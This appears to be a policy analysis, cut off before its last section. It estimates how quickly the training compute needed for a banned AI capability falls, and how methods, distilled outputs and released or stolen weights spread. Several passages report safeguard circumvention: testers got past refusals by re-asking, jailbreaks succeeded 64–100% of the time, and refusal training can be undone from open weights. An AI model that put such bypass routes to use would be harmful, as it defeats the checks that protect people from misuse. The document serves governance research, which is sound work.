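The most capable models improved mainly because developers used more compute. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold, although GPT-4.5's training compute is an outsider's estimate. In the regression, the extra compute alone could explain the whole improvement.

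At lower scores, the compute needed to reach a given score fell sharply. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest training run by a major developer that reached 15%, after correcting for lucky guesses. Google's Flan-UL2 needed about 10²³·¹ FLOP. NVIDIA's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold fall. Shared methods and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to that fall. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold, but the team mentions that number only in passing and doesn't name the model behind it.

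The 50-fold figure also leaves out some of the compute. NVIDIA made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left on 94 billion tokens, and 10²¹·⁴ FLOP covers only the retraining. NVIDIA had trained the larger model on 8 trillion tokens. By the approximation of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, several times more than Flan-UL2 took. Only a developer who already has a stronger model can save 50-fold in this way.

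These results are consistent because developers use better methods differently at the frontier than at a fixed score. At the frontier, they use them to build a more capable model and also add chips, so a 7.5-fold gain from methods is hard to see beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute. At a fixed score, they can use the whole gain to shrink the training run. Small runs also take little enough compute to repeat many times, and, as Minitron shows, the developer of a small model can draw on a larger one. A banned capability would start out at the frontier, where only those with the most compute can reach it. The compute needed to reproduce it would fall in this way mainly after someone had built it and others had built more capable models. If a ban prevented both, small developers would have no stronger model to draw on, and *C* would probably fall more slowly than it did for exam scores.

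Mertens and colleagues also found wide variation within companies. After adjusting for compute and release date, a developer's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th. Some of that gap is specialisation or noise in the scores. Even so, a regulator who estimates *C* from a typical model could overestimate it several times over, which would remove much of the safety margin from a limit set at a tenth of *C*.

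### Better data

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training text. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post presenting an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, objects to using the term for everything compute doesn't explain. Ho also doubts that better designs alone explain the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved 10× a year, the later model should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs look too similar to account for a gain that large. He knows of no better case than Millidge's for crediting most of the gains to data, but he isn't sure the numbers add up, and he thinks scale-dependence mators as well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks down the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 and attributes the largest share, 8×, to better data and 5× to better learning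 algorithms, though the post makes clear that these figures are guesses.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports firmer numbers from an experiment that used one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. Models were trained on combinations of the two, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing both cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, compared with the 44 that multiplying the separate reductions would give.

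Cleaner text may help small models more than large ones, because a large model has enough capacity to absorb junk and still learn the rest. Forethought cites a study that found filtering useful at low compute and harmful at high compute. If so, data improvements would favour small groups, while the Transformer's growing advantage favours large ones. The experiment also ran at too small a scale to show what newer recipes do for large runs, where much of their value lies in keeping training stable. Small groups can download only the public part of this progress. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions of dollars, much of it presumably for material they keep private.

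If data drives much of the fall in *C*, *C* should fall fastest for skills that developers prepare data for, and some evidence supports this. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute on six benchmarks. On four of them, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. Mertens and colleagues likewise found a larger shared saving on a mathematics test (11× instead of 7.5×) and a larger spread within companies (186× instead of 41×).

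No single rate therefore applies to every banned capability. Finding and exploiting software flaws overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, for which companies make huge amounts of training data, so *C* for cyberattacks may fall about as fast as it does for any skill. Few companies have a commercial reason to prepare data on turning a pathogen into a weapon, so *C* for that capability could fall much more slowly, unless general scientific ability turns out to be enough.

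### What an average score leaves out

Developers can prepare their models for a test they know. *How far behind are open models* measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match scores that closed models had already reached. The delay was roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones, whose questions outsiders mostly cannot see. The most likely explanation for the difference is tuning to the public tests and leaked questions, which Scher acknowledged as a problem for his own estimates. Faulty hosting of the open models may also have exaggerated the delay on the private tests. Its authors suspect that the delay on real work is even longer, although they have no direct data on it. Many of the low-compute models behind the estimates of a fast fall in compute are open-weight, so such tuning probably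 makes *C* appear to fall faster than it does.

Dangerous projects also tend to take much longer than most benchmark questions. METR measures the length of task a model can complete by the time the task takes a skilled person. According to a reader's comment on the same post, METR found that Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had a 50% success rate on 58-minute tasks but reached 80% only on 15-minute tasks.

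Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must get each one right. With a 95% chance of success at each step, the whole attack works 19% of the time, and with 99% it works 72% of the time. The two models would get similar scores on an exam. An attacker who can retry unnoticed can make do with the worse model, but one whose first mistake sets off an alarm needs the better one. A treaty that bans a capability would have to specify how reliable a system must be to count as having it, and *C* could be several times higher if the required reliability is high than if it is low.

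### Direct measurements in cybersecurity

Researchers have tracked cyberattack skills more closely than any other dangerous capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on open-weight models in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute thinks would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading cyber model even when it came out.

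So the open models were further behind on the long task, as one would expect if short tests overstate their ability. The institute treats that comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or planning skill. The simulated networks also had no defenders. Still, the overall delay of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months the institute had measured for most of 2025.

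Other measurements give similar delays. Epoch AI's findings page, *Open-weight models*, puts the delay in cyber skills at six to seven months as of October 2026. In May, Epoch AI had found a delay of four months on its general index. Although the dates and models differ, the comparison again suggests that a general score somewhat overstates how widespread a dangerous skill is. Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found a delay of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. There is much less evidence for biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both cyber and biology tasks.

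These skills carry over to real software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. AISI found that, at advertised prices, one full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress.

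Extra computation at run time can make up for a weaker model. When Lyptus gave OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the fivefold increase in tokens was worth about ten months of progress. If weaker models respond similarly, an attacker could eliminate most of the measured delay by paying for more tokens.

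None of these studies measured training compute, so they do not show how fast *C* is falling. If an open developer matches a closed model six months later with half the compute, *C* has fallen at 4× a year. If the open developer needed just as much compute, *C* has not fallen, and the delay shows only how quickly a second company could assemble the chips. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that the gap between release dates differs from the time a particular attacker needs to switch to the new model, and from the time until an actual attack. The cyber results are good evidence that a dangerous capability spreads about as fast as general ability does, within a few months either way. Showing that the compute needed to train it also falls at the same rate would require developers to disclose how much they used.

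### Capabilities that were never expensive

Some harmful capabilities never required a large training run. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) cites a study in which people could identify faces generated by StyleGAN2 only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. StyleGAN2 is an image model with fewer than a billion parameters. Listeners did about as well at identifying synthetic speech from a set of small models, one of which had fewer than ten million parameters.

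Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated the computing power needed to run disinformation, voice-cloning, deepfake and targeted phishing campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten NVIDIA V100s, a data-centre chip from 2017, would provide more computing power than his highest estimate for any of them, and ten cost a few thousand dollars on eBay. His figures are for running the models, and he assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, which he admits is not fully proven.

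Biology has a similar problem. A model trained on DNA or protein sequences does not need to learn language, history or programming, so it can be useful in its own field with far less compute than a general model. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, therefore set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10²⁶.

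The yearly fall in *C* hardly matters for capabilities like these. If *C* is already below *U*, the compute that a group can assemble from unmonitored machines, a compute limit cannot enforce the ban even on the day it takes effect. The measured rates are most useful for broad capabilities that only the largest runs have produced so far, such as carrying out a long attack without human help. Superintelligence, which the draft treaty is mainly meant to prevent, would presumably be one of them.

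## How training methods and finished models reach other developers

When a company finds a way to reach a capability with a tenth of the compute, *C* falls tenfold for that company. *C* stays the same for everyone else until they learn the method or obtain the finished model and no longer need to train one. How long a ban holds therefore depends partly on how fast methods and models spread.

### Papers, code and people

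A published paper can reach developers everywhere within days, but it conveys only what its authors choose to disclose. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies withhold such details partly because they are commercially valuable and partly because others might misuse them. Governments could also try to restrict publication, though free-speech law would make this harder in some countries.

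Even a paper that describes its methods openly can leave readers with months of work, because many small choices about data and settings affect whether a training run succeeds. Fully open projects, such as Karpathy's nanochat, publish those choices too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, whose developers released their data and code as well as the weights, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. So open recipes can be very efficient, but developers have published complete ones mostly for models well below the frontier.

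Staff who change employer bring unpublished knowledge, such as which experiments failed. By 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought this was the main way that efficiency gains spread. The new employer still has to run the training, which might take three months, and the leading developers keep improving in the meantime. Differences in pay also slow this route. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers still move to companies with less compute, for example from OpenAI to France's Mistral AI, but others move in the opposite direction.

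### Finding a method again

Developers can sometimes reproduce a capability knowing little more than that it is possible. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew the broad outline of its design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. It scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took roughly half as much compute.

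The main obstacle to rediscovering a training method is the compute needed to search for it. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need from their rivals' publications. Because experiments need chips, a ban that limits computing power should also slow rediscovery, except where small experiments are enough.

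### DeepSeek's reasoning recipe

In September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first reasoning model, and kept the training method secret. The method improved results on some benchmarks as much as the Transformer had, according to a finding listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1 on reasoning tests, and published both the weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that R1 matched a score that a closed model had first reached 130 days earlier, so OpenAI's secrecy gave it a lead of a little over four months.

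DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3, a general model that it had already trained. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes what it did next. For a trial version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and let it learn by trial and error. Simple rules scored each attempt for correctness and format, so nobody had to write out model solutions. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

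advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a base model that can already sometimes solve some of the problems.

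R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 first on a curated set of worked examples, then by trial and error on reasoning problems. It then used more examples to restore R1's general skills, followed by a final round of trial and error on all kinds of requests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, lists the chips and hours used for this work, and *LLMs4All* (2025) lists them for the base model. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The base model's reported cost works out to about $2 per chip-hour, and the table uses that price for the later stages.

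| Stage | Chips and time | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the base model | 2,048 for 55 days | 2.7 million | $5.6 million |
| R1-Zero | 512 for 198 hours | 101,000 | $203,000 |
| Preparing examples for R1 | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The reasoning work cost about $295,000, or 5% of the cost of the base model. Neither amount includes salaries or earlier experiments, such as DeepSeek's trials of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model. Quoting only the $295,000 as the cost of R1 leaves out about 95% of the computing bill.

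Other developers took up the recipe almost immediately. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) lists two projects from that January. A group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that similar training worked on a model with 7 billion parameters and only 8,000 examples. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open R1, a public effort to reproduce the whole recipe.

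The Hong Kong group didn't have to train a base model, because it started from one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Training a base model of that size, about 7 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens takes about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. The group reproduced R1's training method, but its model was too small to match R1 on all tasks. Anyone who wanted R1's full ability could have downloaded DeepSeek-V3, whose weights were also public, and run only the last stage of training.

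A ban that limits training compute has to count the compute that went into the base model, whoever trained it. If inspectors count only the compute that a developer uses itself, a small group could start from a lawful open-weight model just below the limit and add the missing capability with a twentieth of the compute needed to train such a model from scratch. Even if the limit includes the base model, inspectors would have to notice a run that is small by industry standards.

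### Copying a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a model learns by imitating a stronger model instead of by trial and error. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, the teacher, records the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce them. In the original and stricter sense of the word, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a closed model usually can't see all of these probabilities, but training on its written answers provides much of the benefit.

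DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The scores below come from Epoch AI. The compute figures use the same approximation as above, applied to the active parameters. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | Compute for the base model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
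|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

One pass through 4 billion tokens takes about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter model. That is about 540 hours on one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, or $1,600 at the price Karpathy paid. The student came fairly close to R1. But its base model had taken slightly more compute to train than DeepSeek's, so distillation saved only the compute for the reasoning training. Students with smaller base models save more compute but lose more of R1's performance. The 7-billion-parameter model needed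 less than a quarter of R1's compute and almost matched it on MATH, but scored 24 points lower on AIME and 22 lower on GPQA.

Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and can cut it by much more for a narrow skill. If he is right, a ban on one specific capability is easier to defeat by distillation than a ban on general superintelligence.

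A student can't learn to do something that no teacher can do, because nobody can collect examples of it. A developer can somewhat exceed a teacher's usual performance by asking it the same question many times and keeping only the answers that pass a check. This works only for problems the teacher occasionally solves. Otherwise there are no correct answers to train on, just as GRPO learns nothing from 16 failures. The developer then has to extend the capability through its own training, and Ho expects strong reasoning across many kinds of task to still take large-scale trial and error.

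So if a ban stops everyone from building the forbidden system, distillation can't produce it. But distillation can still bring many more developers up to the level of the best lawful models, which makes the forbidden capability easier for them to reach. If someone has already built the system and sells access to it, customers could copy much of it. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1.

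How much Chinese developers rely on distillation from American models is disputed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that it explains at most a small part of the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3. He credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training environments.

A company can block distillation by keeping its best model to itself or limiting access to selected customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish without help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that about five months later Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the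 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also assessed GLM-5.3 and rated its cyber abilities highly. Z.ai probably did not develop these abilities by copying Mythos Preview's answers, since it had no ordinary access to them. Withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of some months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

### Stolen and released weights

Someone who has a copy of a finished model's weights does not need to repeat the training, so *C* no longer matters to them. They need only enough chips to run the model.

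Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in the autumn of 2026, is currently the strongest open-weight model. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a compressed version takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to a report on the Chinese technology site IT Home (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). The download takes just over three hours at one gigabit per second. The model is far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Holding the compressed weights alone takes 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Three rented machines with eight H100s each would leave some room for the working data and would cost $72 an hour at Karpathy's price.

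The hardware requirement also falls as developers fit the same ability into smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best models within a year. Someone who can't afford three servers may therefore be able to run a comparable model on a consumer card if they wait that long.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. AISI notes that developers lose these options once they publish the weights, and that anyone who has the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending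 on the test.

Theft spreads a model's weights just as a public release does, but to fewer people at first. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Good security can stop many of them, but Barnett warns that an attacker might recover weights from a chip's physical behaviour, and that a developer would have a much easier time than an outsider extracting weights from its own secured hardware. If the thief shares the weights with only a few others, the authorities might still contain the spread, but they could hardly prove that no other copies exist.

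A few companies decide whether to release the strongest open models, so a government could stop future releases more easily than it could stop researchers from talking to one another. Some companies have also changed their own policies on releasing models. After DeepSeek released R1, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open weights, moved toward closed models and then said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

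### The current lag

Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The first of these delays includes the 29 days after Moonshot published the weights. On the day of publication, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models were two to four months behind at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) and Kimi K3 (95 days). Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, in which case the true delays are longer.

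In cybersecurity the delay is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, gives a delay of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a test on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concluded that the gap it had measured in July had broadly held, even though closed models had made unusually large jumps in the spring.

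The general lag has also been fairly steady. Epoch AI put it at about three months in October 2025, close to its later figure of four. These delays arose while leading companies were free to build whatever they could and others were free to publish what they built, so they are a poor guide to how long a ban would last if everyone obeyed it. They are more useful for estimating how much time a government would have to act if a dangerous capability appeared in a closed model before any ban existed. Recent evidence suggests it would have between two and seven months before anyone could download a model with a similar capability.

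### What leading companies keep private

These delays have stayed short as companies have published less, which suggests that secrecy does not work well. They have stayed short even though some of the followers are much poorer. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, yet Z.ai's models are only months behind.

Private know-how seems to matter less at the frontier than below it. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as compute-efficient as others. The team counts good datasets and access to a teacher model as part of this advantage, so not all of it comes from secret techniques. Some followers could get the same benefit by distillation, without learning the leader's methods.

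The documented cases of rediscovery probably make secrecy look weaker than it is. Other developers knew that AlphaFold 2 and o1 existed and roughly what they did, and many capable people tried to match them. An unannounced improvement in data or training attracts no such effort, and outsiders cannot count the methods that nobody has copied. Pilz and colleagues expected secrecy to concentrate efficiency gains in the leading companies for this reason.

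Some advantages would be hard to copy even from a full description. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. A rival with fewer users can't get that feedback from a paper. Epoch AI says that the leaders can run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research, and that the new American data centres may widen the gap in compute. Either could lengthen the lag over the next few years.

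A ban's effectiveness depends on the know-how of the least skilled groups that might break it, as well as that of the leaders. A company such as Z.ai has experienced staff and can run thousands of experiments, but a small group outside the industry has only what others have published, so its *C* could be many times higher than the best developer's. This gap helps protect the ban, but it disappears for any capability with a complete open recipe or downloadable weights.

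## How long before a smaller budget is enough

A small group with a complete recipe still has to pay for the training run. How long it must wait depends on what the first run cost, how much the group can spend, and how fast algorithms and chips improve.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, asked what would happen if AI systems needed less training data. They expected an access effect, in which more actors can reach a given level of performance because it takes less data, and a performance effect, in which each actor gets better results from the data it already has. They thought the common assumption that such progress would erode the lead of data-rich companies was only partly right, because those companies also improve and often have more to gain from doing so.

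Pilz and colleagues applied the same reasoning to money spent on compute. In their model, dollars buy operations and operations buy performance:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

The inner function, *f*ₕ, is hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. The outer function, *f*ₐ, is algorithmic efficiency, how much performance those operations produce. Because both improve over time, a fixed investment buys more performance each year, and the investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls.

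In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe how three actors come to reach an unnamed "Capability X". The large investor is a company trying to build the most capable models. The secondary actor spends heavily on training but doesn't try to lead. The third is an individual or a small research group. At the start, none of them can reach Capability X. As compute efficiency rises, the large investor reaches it first, then the secondary actor, then the individual or small group. By then, the large investor has moved on to something stronger. Heim and Pilz use the term "critical period" for the time between the first actor's success and the point when many poorer groups can repeat it. They want governments to use this period to prepare.

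The model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that all actors get the same efficiency gains, and that each can use only models it trained itself. The last two assumptions fail because some methods are unpublished and because actors can distill other developers' models or download their weights. The first is wrong for the leading developers, since the cost of the largest training runs rises 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

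The model wasn't built to show the effects of a possession ban. Developers who obey the ban have to stop short of Capability X, however much they could spend, while the access effect continues for anyone willing to break the ban. So when the first poorly funded group reaches Capability X, there might be no lawful developer with a stronger model to use for defence.

### From a rate to a date

The model gives an order of arrival but no dates. To get dates, let *a* be the factor by which the compute needed falls each year and *h* the factor by which the operations bought per dollar rise. After *t* years, the original training run costs its first price divided by (*a* × *h*)ᵗ. Setting this equal to an actor's budget and solving for *t* gives

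*t* = ln(first cost ÷ budget) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

Suppose a developer first reaches a capability with 10²⁶ FLOP, at a cost of $100 million. The table shows how many years pass before a smaller budget is enough, for three estimates of *a*: the older 3×, Anson Ho's 10× and Scher's 20×. It uses 1.3 for *h*, as does *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

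| Budget | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.7 years | 0.9 years | 0.7 years |
| $1 million | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| $100,000 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| $10,000 | 6.8 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Each tenfold cut in the budget adds the same wait, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio. Changes in *a* matter much more at low values than above 10. Going from 3× to 10× nearly halves the wait, while going from 10× to 20× shortens it by only a fifth. Across Ho's 80% interval, from 2× to 50×, a $1 million budget becomes enough after 1.1 to 4.8 years.

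The first cost is easier to pin down. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume that developers get 15–35% of peak speed in pre-training on H800s and pay $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. A figure of $100 million is therefore low, but not absurd. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saying that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the true first cost were $300 million, every wait in the table would be about ten months longer at *a* = 3 and five months longer at *a* = 10.

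Three past cases give a rough check on the formula. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a combined gain (*a* × *h*) of about 3.8 times a year. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a gain of about 3.2 times a year. The 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 took seven years, a gain of 2.5 times a year. The slowest column in the table assumes *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.3, a combined gain of 3.9 times a year, which is faster than in all three cases.

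This is some reason to take the first column seriously. But these old targets needed little or no post-training, which is the source of much of the recent progress, and people weren't trying to reproduce GPT-2 as cheaply as possible throughout those seven years. The middle column still seems the better guess for a capability like those of 2026, with the first as a plausible slow case.

### How fast chips get cheaper

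The value of 1.3 for *h* may be out of date. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by inflation-adjusted spending on them. It found that performance per dollar rose 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch weighted each operation by the number of bits it handles, so the estimate excludes the one-off gain from switching to less precise arithmetic.

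Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. A drafter who measured *h* only in the first half of this period would have concluded that hardware hardly mattered, even though *h* was near 2 in the second half.

With *h* at 1.5 instead of 1.3, the wait for a $1 million budget falls from 3.4 years to 3.1 at *a* = 3, and from 1.8 to 1.7 at *a* = 10. If chips stopped getting cheaper, the wait would be 4.2 years at *a* = 3 and 2.0 years at *a* = 10. Freezing hardware progress would therefore lengthen the wait by between a few months and a little over a year, as long as algorithms kept improving at these rates.

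These figures use purchase prices, but a small group would probably rent, and rental prices have recently risen. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year, and suspected that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the cause. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices at 75 providers. For a group of chips released between 2020 and 2023, which includes the H100, the median on-demand price rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest chips, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45.

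Renting the older chips at those prices gives an *h* of about 0.92, and the wait for a $1 million budget becomes 4.5 years at *a* = 3 or 2.1 years at *a* = 10. The medians are rough because they depend on which providers list which chips in a given month. Money is also not always enough to get chips in a shortage, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster to buying drugs. Prices are unlikely to keep rising for a decade while chips improve, but a ban meant to last three or four years could fall entirely within a period of rising prices.

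### Why the rates may not stay constant

Progress isn't quite as even over time, or as uniform across sizes of run, as the formula implies. The largest algorithmic savings have tended to appear in large runs, so the compute needed should fall more slowly as a capability comes within reach of small budgets. Suppose the compute needed falls 10× a year until the run costs $1 million, and 3× a year after that. The $1 million budget still becomes enough after 1.8 years, but the $10,000 budget becomes enough after 5.2 years instead of 3.6.

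A single discovery could instead shorten the wait. A new method that cut the compute needed tenfold overnight would take 1.7 years off every remaining wait at *a* = 3, and 0.9 years at *a* = 10. Scher and Thiergart also warn that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress. They expect this speedup fairly early, because the work is mostly intellectual and a better algorithm can go straight into the next training run, whereas a better chip first needs a factory to produce it.

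The wait is shorter if the group's budget grows. If a group doubles its spending every year, *a* × *h* in the formula becomes 2 × *a* × *h*. For a group that starts with $1 million, the wait falls from 3.4 years to 2.2 at *a* = 3, and from 1.8 years to 1.4 at *a* = 10. Doubling is modest by industry standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4× a year and OpenAI's at 3×.

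It is also unclear when the wait begins. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the large investor builds Capability X and everyone can see what it cost. If everyone obeys a ban, nobody builds it, so drafters have to guess that first cost. The wait starts when a $100 million run could have succeeded, whether or not anyone tried, and drafters who notice this a year late lose a year of warning. However, *a* would probably be lower under the ban, since outsiders would have no finished system to imitate.

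### What the final training run leaves out

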